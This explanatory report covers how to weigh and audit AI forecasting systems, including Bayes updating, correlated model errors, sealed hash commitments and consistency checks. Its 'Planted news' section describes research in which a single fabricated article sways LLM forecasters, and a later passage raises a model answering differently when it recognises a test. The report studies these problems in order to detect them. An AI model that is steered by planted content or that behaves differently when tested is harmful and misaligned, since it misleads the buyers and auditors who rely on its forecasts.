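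Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows what it assumes. Suppose the source's full record covers 1,000 disputes, of which 50 ended in strikes. The source forecast about 15% in 8 of those 50 disputes (16%) and in 92 of the other 950 (9.7%). A 15% forecast is therefore about 1.65 times as common before a strike as before a settlement. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × 1.65

With no other information, the old odds are 50 to 950. Multiplying them by 1.65 gives a probability of 8%. But suppose the authority's staff have heard privately that the talks are going badly, and would have put the chance at 10% before seeing the forecast. The same calculation gives 15.5%, and they should move the cargo after all. The calculation is correct only if the forecast's source had not heard the same news.

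The 8% is itself an estimate. Suppose that before looking at the record, the authority would have trusted the 15% as much as if 20 past forecasts had supported it. It can then add 20 imaginary disputes, three of which ended in strikes, to the real ones.

| Forecasts near 15% | Strikes | 95% range for the true frequency | Authority's estimate | Move the cargo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 2% to 25% | 11.1% | Yes |
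| 100 | 8 | 4% to 15% | 9.2% | No |
| 1,000 | 80 | 6% to 10% | 8.1% | No |

The observed frequency is 8% in every row, but 25 forecasts are too few to reverse the decision. A more sceptical authority, which gave the face value only as much weight as five past forecasts, would estimate 9.2% from those 25 forecasts and leave the cargo in port. When a record is short, the decision can depend on how much the user initially trusted the source.

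### Has the user already counted this information?

*Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris, 1977) proves that when a calibrated expert forecasts a quantity, the user should multiply the expert's probabilities by their own prior ones. For a yes-or-no question, this can produce a badly wrong forecast if the two share information. Suppose the expert and the user both put the chance of a strike at 5% because 5% of such disputes end in strikes. Multiplying their odds gives a chance of 0.3%, although neither knew anything that made a strike less likely than usual.

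The more common danger is counting the same news twice. In the authority's original decision, rerouting is worthwhile only if the chance of a strike is above 50%. The staff start at 20%, then read a newspaper report of a leaked union memo that is three times as likely to appear before a strike as before a settlement. That raises their estimate to 43%. An opaque bot now also forecasts 43%. If its forecast is based on separate evidence of the same strength, the combined estimate is 69%, and the authority should reroute. If it is based on the same newspaper report, the estimate should stay at 43%. Because the bot's forecast is the same in both cases, only someone who can see its inputs can tell which case applies when the authority has to decide.

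Over many questions, though, a user can measure the overlap without seeing the method. They record their own estimate or the market price beside each of the source's forecasts, then calculate which weighted average would have had the best Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* reports this calculation for an AI system and prediction markets. In heavily traded markets, the best blend gave the AI about a third of the weight (95% interval 12% to 47%). The blend scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the AI alone, so including the AI's forecasts improved on the price even though they were less accurate.

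On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI received 87% of the weight, and adding the market price did not improve the forecast. However, the AI's score of 0.075 matches that of a version that had already been given the price, which would explain why adding it again made no difference. Both results come from backtests, where any leaked information would increase the AI's weight. In a busy market, a cautious buyer would start by giving the AI less than a third of the weight and raise that share as live results came in.

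### How many opinions do ten bots provide?

Asking more sources helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose n sources are equally accurate, the variance of each one's error is σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent sources it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the n correlated ones are worth:

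m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the formula that reduced fifty state election results to about five. Broomell and Budescu (*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, 2009) credit it to Clemen and Winkler (*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, 1985). Ten sources correlated at 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth no more than 1.25. Two sources correlated at 0.2 are worth 1.7, so a port authority would do better with two very different forecasters than with any number of similar ones.

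Many forecasting bots use the same few language models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 past Metaculus questions without search. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At that correlation, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

That figure probably exaggerates the problem because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faces the same outcome. If two forecasters independently misjudged events with a true chance of 50%, each typically by 20 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86 by Spiro's measure.

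Questions with a known numerical answer avoid this difficulty because chance doesn't affect the outcome. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors of 15 small models on such questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. At 0.65, the 15 models are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Running one model many times averages out the random variation between runs but leaves the mistake that the model makes every time.

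A user can calculate the benefit of averaging without measuring any correlations. For a single question with outcome y, forecasts p₁ to pₙ and their average p̄,

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is the spread of the forecasts, which the user can see before the event. Averaging three bots' forecasts of 68%, 70% and 72% improves on their average Brier score by only 0.0003 whatever the outcome, while averaging forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% improves on it by 0.027. The seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) gave such similar forecasts for 104 football matches (an average correlation of 0.943) that combining them improved the score by 0.0047.

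Agreement between bots is therefore weak confirmation. If ten of them put the chance of a strike at 70%, the authority should not raise the combined forecast to 85% or 90%, though it might if the forecasts came from ten people who had each found a different clue.

Combining models that differ from one another helps somewhat. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but excluding it hurt the team more than excluding any other model, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. The researchers work for the forecasting company Mantic, and they chose and scored the teams on the same questions, so the exact gains may not hold on new ones. Picking the top models on a leaderboard could be a poor way to get diverse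 forecasts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, as were models from the same developer.

Human forecasters could lose their independence too if they all consult the same models. Spiro compared Metaculus users' forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's launch and, after accounting for new information, found no significant movement towards the models' answers. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured.

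### Combining a forecast with one's own

An equal average of two forecasts can be worse than the better one, especially if their errors are correlated. Suppose the source is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the authority's staff by 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average is typically wrong by 10.9 points, so the authority would do better to use the source alone. The best weight for the staff's opinion is one-seventh, which reduces the typical error to 9.8 points.

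*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a live contest to predict how well new ventures would do. The best model's ranking of the ventures had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, and averaging it with the best human's ranking lowered the correlation to 0.67. The study tested simple averages of separate rankings and did not let people and models discuss the ventures, so people may still have had something to add.

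Someone who knows only that an AI forecast meets a minimum level of accuracy can still sometimes be certain of gaining from it. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prove that a small adjustment towards the AI's new information is always safe if the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go in the opposite direction. If the two tend to make the same errors, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the overlap.

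Byun and Wilder then tested GPT-5 on the results of 43 social science experiments that people had also forecast. The model's errors had a correlation of 0.22 with the human errors, and using the model reduced the squared error of the human forecasts by about 3%. Prompting the model to take a contrarian view made its own forecasts worse, but its errors then tended to offset the human ones, and the reduction rose to about 6%. This was the best of several prompts, so some of the gain may be luck. Even so, a less accurate model can be more useful to someone who already has an opinion.

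### Overriding a more accurate source

People often have the final say over a forecast that is better than their own. They may make the forecast worse, as Feddersen's participants did, or stop using its source because of algorithm aversion.

A small experiment suggests that how people consult an AI system matters a great deal. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to answer live Polymarket questions, some with a language model and some without, and then grouped those with a model by how they used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% scores 25.

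| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

People who started with a guess and used the AI to check it did worse than people with no AI. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI did better than any model alone, the best of which scored 4.6.

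These results justify a larger experiment, but they are too weak to base policy on. Each team answered only ten questions, and because people chose how to use the AI, the best group may have done well because it contained the best forecasters. Anyone who looked up the Polymarket price could have scored about 3.5 without much reasoning, and Ming reports no safeguard against this.

An organisation can find out whether its overrides help by saving the source's original forecast and the reason for the change each time someone overrides it. If the changed forecasts score worse than the originals after 50 or 100 questions, staff should make fewer changes. The reasons would show whether some kinds of override, such as those based on private news from the negotiations, are worth keeping.

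### Stakes, time and alternatives

How much weight to give a forecast matters only if reasonable corrections to it fall on both sides of the threshold for acting. If a strike would also cost the port authority a $1 million contract that moving the cargo would save, the total loss would be $2 million and the threshold would fall to 5%. The authority should move the cargo whether the chance of a strike is 8% or 15%, so it doesn't need to decide how much to trust the source.

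Higher stakes also justify more checking. If the authority moves the cargo when the true chance is 8%, it wastes $20,000 on average, which wouldn't pay for much of an investigation into the source. If every sum were 100 times as large, the threshold would still be 10%, but the same mistake would waste $2 million. An audit or a second, very different source could then easily be worth the fee.

The authority should rely less on a forecast when it can wait for better information. Suppose it estimates an 11% chance of a strike, a union vote next week will settle the matter, and moving the cargo after the vote would cost $150,000. Waiting would cost an average of $16,500 (11% of $150,000), compared with $100,000 for moving the cargo now. If the ships needed a month's notice, the authority couldn't wait, and the 11% estimate would be the best guide available.

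A doubtful forecast may be enough to justify a precaution that is cheap and easy to cancel. People sometimes demand stronger evidence for acting than for doing nothing because they think action is hard to reverse. Here inaction is harder to reverse, since the authority can bring the cargo back after moving it but can't restore it once it has spoiled.

The right weight also depends on what the user would rely on otherwise. A heavily traded market is a strong alternative. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market (lower is better). The market's confidence also matters. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that when Claude and the market disagreed by more than 20 percentage points, Claude's forecast beat the market's in 81% of cases where the price implied a toss-up, but in only 20% of cases where the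 price strongly favored one outcome. A user might therefore give a language model's forecast substantial weight when the market price is 50%, but very little when it is 97%.

Most port disputes have no prediction market, so the alternative to the bot's forecast may be a past frequency or a manager's guess. A source with a modest record can deserve most of the weight if the alternative is poor. If there is no time to find another source, IFP's review recommends a simple anonymous poll of colleagues. The authority's staff could each write down a probability before seeing the bot's forecast, so that it doesn't influence their answers.

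## What would it take to verify an AI forecasting system?

Suppose a company tells the port authority that its AI system has beaten the market price on 500 live questions, but won't publish the method. The authority can still check a good deal. It should start with the record of forecasts, because every later check assumes these are the forecasts the system made at the time.

### A record nobody can edit

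Records of past forecasts can change after the fact. I/B/E/S is a commercial database of stock analysts' forecasts and recommendations. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of the recommendations, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the recommendations differed from one copy to the next, because they had been altered, added or deleted, or had lost the analyst's name. The changes varied systematically with the analyst's reputation and the boldness of the recommendation. *Analysts' annual earnings forecasts and changes to the I/B/E/S database* (2021) compared 2009 and 2015 versions of the earnings forecasts for the same period, and found that the past forecasts were more accurate and less biased in the newer version. A buyer with only that version would have thought better of the analysts. These changes don't prove that anyone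 cheated, since they may have corrected real mistakes.

A cryptographic hash can reveal whether a forecast was edited later. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing one digit produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. The company can therefore write "dock strike before June 30: 70%" in a file, publish only the hash, and release the file after the dispute. If it has changed 70% to 90% in the meantime, the released file's hash won't match the published one.

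The file also needs a long random number, called a salt. Without one, a competitor could hash the same sentence with 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, and discover the forecast in at most 101 tries.

The hash also needs a reliable date. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a protocol for testing predictions about which research topics will grow, anchors its hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. If the forecasters withdraw a list, its hash stays on record. For two of the bets, they also hash the full list of candidate topics, so that readers can later calculate how well random picks would have done. *Hard to Fool* (2026), a system for testing trading ideas, includes the hash of each log entry in the next one, so deleting a bad result from the middle of the log would break the chain of hashes.

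Volcanologists are using sealed forecasts for Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 km off Oregon. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (*Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, 2025) post the hashes of their forecasts in a public archive about once a month, and posted their twelfth release in November 2026. They promise to publish every forecast, right or wrong, after the next eruption. Until then, sealing the forecasts avoids public speculation. In a labour dispute, it would also keep a forecast from influencing the negotiators.

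But Lei and colleagues plan to develop their criteria for a successful forecast after they open the files. By then they will know the outcome, and a hash doesn't prevent anyone from choosing criteria that favor the forecast. *Hard to Fool* avoids this problem by registering, before the data exist, the code that will calculate the verdict. A forecasting company could do the same with its scoring rule and baseline.

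### Running many systems and revealing one

A company can build a misleading record from genuine hashes. It could seal one file that gives the strike a 100% chance and another that gives it 0%, then open only the one that turns out to be right. For ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 files would cover every possible set of answers, so one file would have all ten right.

A company can also do this without obvious fraud. Suppose it runs 27 systems on the same 100 questions and none has a real advantage over the market. With the spread of 0.15 used earlier, luck typically moves each system's average Brier score by 0.015. If their luck is independent, the best of the 27 will appear to beat the market by about 0.03. The company can then publish only that system's forecasts, all authentic and correctly dated.

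*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. It let a few companies test many variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with those companies. The practice of testing many variants and publishing only the best result has a longer history in finance.

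Fund managers sometimes start several funds privately and open only the successful ones to the public. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that while these funds were private, they beat others by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. The advantage disappeared once the public could invest. Darden's *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a firm that started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into it, but its performance after it opened to the public was mediocre.

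Advance registration solves this problem if the score counts only forecasts made after registration. The company would enter each system in a public register with its owner, version, questions, scoring rule and end date. It could still run 27 systems privately and register the best, but the luck that made that system the best would not help it with new questions.

The register must also penalise missing forecasts. ForecastBench replaces them with 50%, according to *The copier line*. That is reasonable when a system fails to answer, but too generous when a company refuses to open a sealed forecast. A 95% forecast of an event that didn't happen has a Brier score of 0.90, and withholding it would improve the score to 0.25 under that rule. An unopened file should therefore get the worst possible score, 1.

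Registration doesn't help if buyers can't see the failures. *Star Creation* points out that US rules stop fund companies from advertising a fund's pre-registration results. But a company can register several funds, drop the losers and promote the winner without disclosing how it chose. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time.

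The people who run the register also need to know who owns each system. In Foresight Arena, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark, AI programs submit hashed forecasts, reveal them after the deadline, and get scores that anyone can recalculate. But anyone with a blockchain address can register, so one company could enter 27 times under different addresses. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows only one prize-eligible bot per user, a rule that works as long as Metaculus can tell when several users are working together.

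### Questions, versions and baselines

A registered system can still look good if its questions are easy, so someone other than the company should write the questions and determine their outcomes. The company can still keep its method secret. ForecastBench accepts systems with secret code, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. After 14 days, ForecastBench begins publishing forecasts on questions that have resolved, so outsiders can calculate the scores.

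The system also has to stay the same throughout the test. In a 2024 contest, Metaculus encouraged people to update their bots whenever they had a better idea. This helps improve the bots, but the final score may combine results from several different systems. A company that wants to verify one system could hash its code, prompts and settings, name the exact language model, and begin a new entry after any change. The buyer must also confirm that the version on sale is the one tested. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee this for the models on its leaderboard.

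The company should also save each search the system makes and a copy of every page it reads, so that an auditor can rerun the forecast on the same evidence. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, use this idea in a backtest. They saved a collection of Reddit posts, let models read only those written before a chosen date, and compared the forecasts with the Polymarket price on that date. Because the collection never changes, other researchers can repeat the test years later.

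In a live test, these logs would also show whether the system found a market price or somebody else's forecast. Published descriptions are often too incomplete for readers to tell. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the software around the language model.

If the test compares the system with people, the organisers must hide the human forecasts until the deadline, as Metaculus does with its Pros. Otherwise, a bot could match the people by copying them. Paleka and colleagues cite a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. The human forecasts should also be recent, since a comparison with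 people who forecast in 2024 led to the dispute between Good Judgment and ForecastBench.

Where the system can see a market price, the company should report how much it improves on that price. *The copier line* recommends that ForecastBench publish the score an entrant would get by copying the market price. The paper also found that half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves even an excellent forecaster little room to improve on them. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results on questions where the market was uncertain.

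### Checks that need no outcomes

A live test takes months, but an auditor can check a system's forecasts for contradictions on the first day. Suppose a port authority asks a bot for the chance of a strike before the end of June and gets 60%, then asks in a separate session for the chance of no strike and gets 55%. The two should sum to 100%, but they sum to 115%. If the bot had to buy bets that pay $1 at those prices, a trader could sell it both for $1.15 and pay out only $1 whatever happened.

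The bot's answers to related questions must also be consistent. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that union members vote to authorise a strike, and an 80% chance of a strike if they do. The chance that they authorise a strike and then hold one must be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If the bot gives 30% when asked for that chance directly, at least one of its three answers is wrong, although the check can't show which.

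In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested ten rules of this kind. They measured each contradiction by the profit it would guarantee a trader, which gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% to opposite questions miss the correct total of 100% by ten points, as do answers of 89% and 1%, but the second pair is more than five times as bad on this measure. They counted a check as failed if the contradiction was at least as bad as the one in the first pair. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks on opposite questions taken from forecasting sites.

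They then tested whether inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate, using forecasters built from eight language models. A correlation near 1 in this table means that forecasters with larger contradictions also had worse Brier scores.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
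| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Chance of "A and B" fits the separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of "A or B" fits the separate chances | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules tracked accuracy best, while the simplest rule did not track it on the news questions. The 0.92 probably overstates how well the method works, because it is the highest of 40 correlations (ten rules, two sets of questions and two ways to measure contradictions). Models that do better at one task also tend to do better at others. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than the correlations for all ten rules combined.

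A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. A bot that gives a 20% chance of a strike and an 80% chance of no strike is consistent, even if the evidence supports a 70% chance of a strike. A bot that answers 50% to every question satisfies several of the consistency rules. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A company could make the same adjustment before an audit, so the auditor should choose the questions and ask related ones in separate sessions.

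Consistency checks are most useful for forecasts of distant events. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. A buyer could reject a system now if its forecasts contradict each other, but would have to wait for the outcomes to learn whether a system that passed was accurate.

### Planted news

An honest company can still sell distorted forecasts if its system reads false information. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested whether one invented news article could influence a forecast. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets, and kept the articles in a private archive. When a model read an invented article that contradicted its original forecast, it switched to the outcome the article supported 82% of the time on the share questions and 74% on the market questions. A genuine article in the same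 position changed only about a fifth of forecasts.

They also rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from published descriptions and let both search the archive as they normally would. The table shows how often each system found the article, and how often forecasts that had contradicted the article changed to agree with it.

| Questions | AIA: found | AIA: switched | Grok: found | Grok: switched |
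|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sport | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic data | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

Some forecasts switch by chance. When a simpler system hadn't found the article, about 20% of its forecasts switched on the share questions and 5% on the market questions. The article's effect on political forecasts is therefore very large, while its effect on share-price forecasts is more modest. Thorough searching made the problem worse, since the simpler system found the article in only 17% of runs on the same share questions.

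The archives were small, with at most 4,521 passages for each period, so a planted article might be harder to find on the real web. But Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar weakness with a collection of 17.4 million articles. They tested small open-weight models on 500 past ForecastBench questions, and a single article moved 56% of the forecasts it targeted from one side of 50% to the other. Labelling the articles as the work of a major news agency rather than an obscure blog made almost no difference.

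Average accuracy may not reveal the manipulation. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, the invented articles sometimes pointed towards the real outcome by chance. The system became more accurate on those questions and less accurate on the others, so its average barely changed, and a buyer who monitored only the average would probably not notice the attack. In Lu and Zhang's main test, the articles always opposed the system's original forecast. Five articles per question worsened one system's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37, a change the same buyer would notice.

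Language models are poor at telling fake articles from real ones. The models that Zhang and Stadie tested flagged 98% of the invented articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. The two best published defences together stopped small attacks but failed against a larger one. Even without an attack, the defences changed 29% of the system's decisions and discarded 39% of the real news.

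An auditor can measure this weakness by adding invented articles to a private copy of the news archive and reporting how many forecasts change. For an important decision, the port authority could also use the retrieval log to rerun the forecast without its most influential article. If removing that article lowers the forecast chance of a strike from 70% to 30%, the authority should call the union before rerouting the cargo.

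### A stake in the answer

The company itself may want a customer to believe something false, perhaps because it has bet on the outcome or sells rerouting services. Suppose it makes 200 accurate forecasts a year and reports all but five honestly, shifting those five by 30 percentage points. Each shift adds 0.09 to that forecast's expected Brier score, so together the five raise the year's average by only 0.00225. Even an effect twice that size would take more than 5,000 questions to detect.

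Rerunning the registered system on the saved evidence is a much better test. If an auditor gets about 40% each time and the customer received 70%, the company must explain the difference. Rerunning the system would not catch a bias built into it before registration, so the company should also disclose its bets and other interests. The auditor can then look for a pattern in the forecasts on questions where the company stands to gain.

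A system may also behave differently when tested. The company could spend more on computing for contest questions, or the model might recognise a benchmark and answer more carefully. An auditor could check for this by sending the same question at the same moment through the contest and an ordinary customer account. If ten runs through the contest average 70% and ten through the customer account average 58%, and such gaps recur across many questions, the contest score doesn't describe the product customers use. The auditor doesn't have to wait for outcomes, but the test works only if the company can't identify the auditor's account.

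### Audits in confidence

Many of these checks require access to code and logs that a company won't publish. An auditor can examine this material under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the findings. AI companies made several such arrangements for safety testing in 2026.

An auditor of a forecasting company could check that the registered version is the one customers use, look for unregistered systems, and rerun a random sample of forecasts. If the company had altered 5% of its forecasts, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A language model's answers vary between runs, so the auditor might repeat each forecast five times. This would cost $2,400 at $8 a run, the price of the FutureSearch forecast mentioned earlier, which is probably far less than the cost of the auditor's time.

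The auditor should test the system promptly, because it may soon be impossible to run. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues wanted to include a system that Halawi's team had built that year in their consistency tests, but they couldn't run it because outside services it relied on had changed. Even if a forecasting company saves its own code and evidence, it can't make another company keep an old language model available.

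Confidential audits also require the public to trust the auditor. If the forecasting company chooses and pays the auditor and can end the arrangement at any time, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A buyer should ask who selected the sample and whether the company could have stopped publication.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could replace some of this trust. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The forecasting company would first publish a hash of the model's weights. With each forecast, it would supply a proof that a model with those weights produced the forecast from a particular input. The port authority's software could check the proof without access to the weights.

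This would stop the company from secretly substituting a cheaper model or changing the output. It would not show that the model was accurate, that the news articles in the input were genuine, or that the company hadn't run the model 20 times and chosen the answer it liked. To rule out such selection, the company would also have to commit in advance to the number of runs and the source of any randomness.

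Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. If it took 1,000 times as much, proving an $8 forecast would cost about $8,000, which might be acceptable for an occasional check but not for every forecast. Secure hardware is cheaper. A special chip runs the model and signs a statement identifying the software it ran, but the buyer must trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences against tampering.

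Many forecasting companies couldn't supply either kind of evidence on their own because they rent their language models. GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring 2026 bot tournament, uses models from OpenAI and others through online services, according to the description that Metaculus published. Its developer doesn't have the weights, so only the companies that run the models could prove which model produced an answer.

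### Who keeps the score?

The organisation that runs a contest can be biased too. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that collecting track records alone might provide 80% of the benefit of prediction markets. In *The Trouble With Track Records*, on Overcoming Bias, he warns that whoever keeps the records could edit the history, change the scoring to favour certain people, give those people a better view of the group's forecast, or redefine that forecast to get a preferred answer. His example is the editing of stock analysts' records.

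Hanson argues that betting markets are harder to corrupt because every bet has two sides, and the loser will complain if someone changes the terms. Traders can also compare several independent markets and profit if someone distorts the price in one of them.

Public hashes and scoring rules fixed in advance address much of Hanson's concern about edited histories and changed scores, but they don't prevent an organiser from giving some contestants more information than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Companies could use that data to tune their models to the contest. A forecasting contest would need to publish who can see the questions, the crowd's forecasts and the results, and when they can see them.

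Markets have weaknesses too. A wealthy trader can move the price in a small market, and somebody still has to settle the bets. Profits also depend on more than accuracy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day experiment in which six language models traded with real money. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%. A buyer's opinion of the models would have depended heavily on which market they looked at.

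A market on a strike at a single port would probably attract too few traders to produce a useful price. The authority could still apply Hanson's point about having two sides by letting two competing forecasting companies each keep a full copy of the record. If someone changed an entry to favour one company, the other would have a reason to object and its own copy as evidence.
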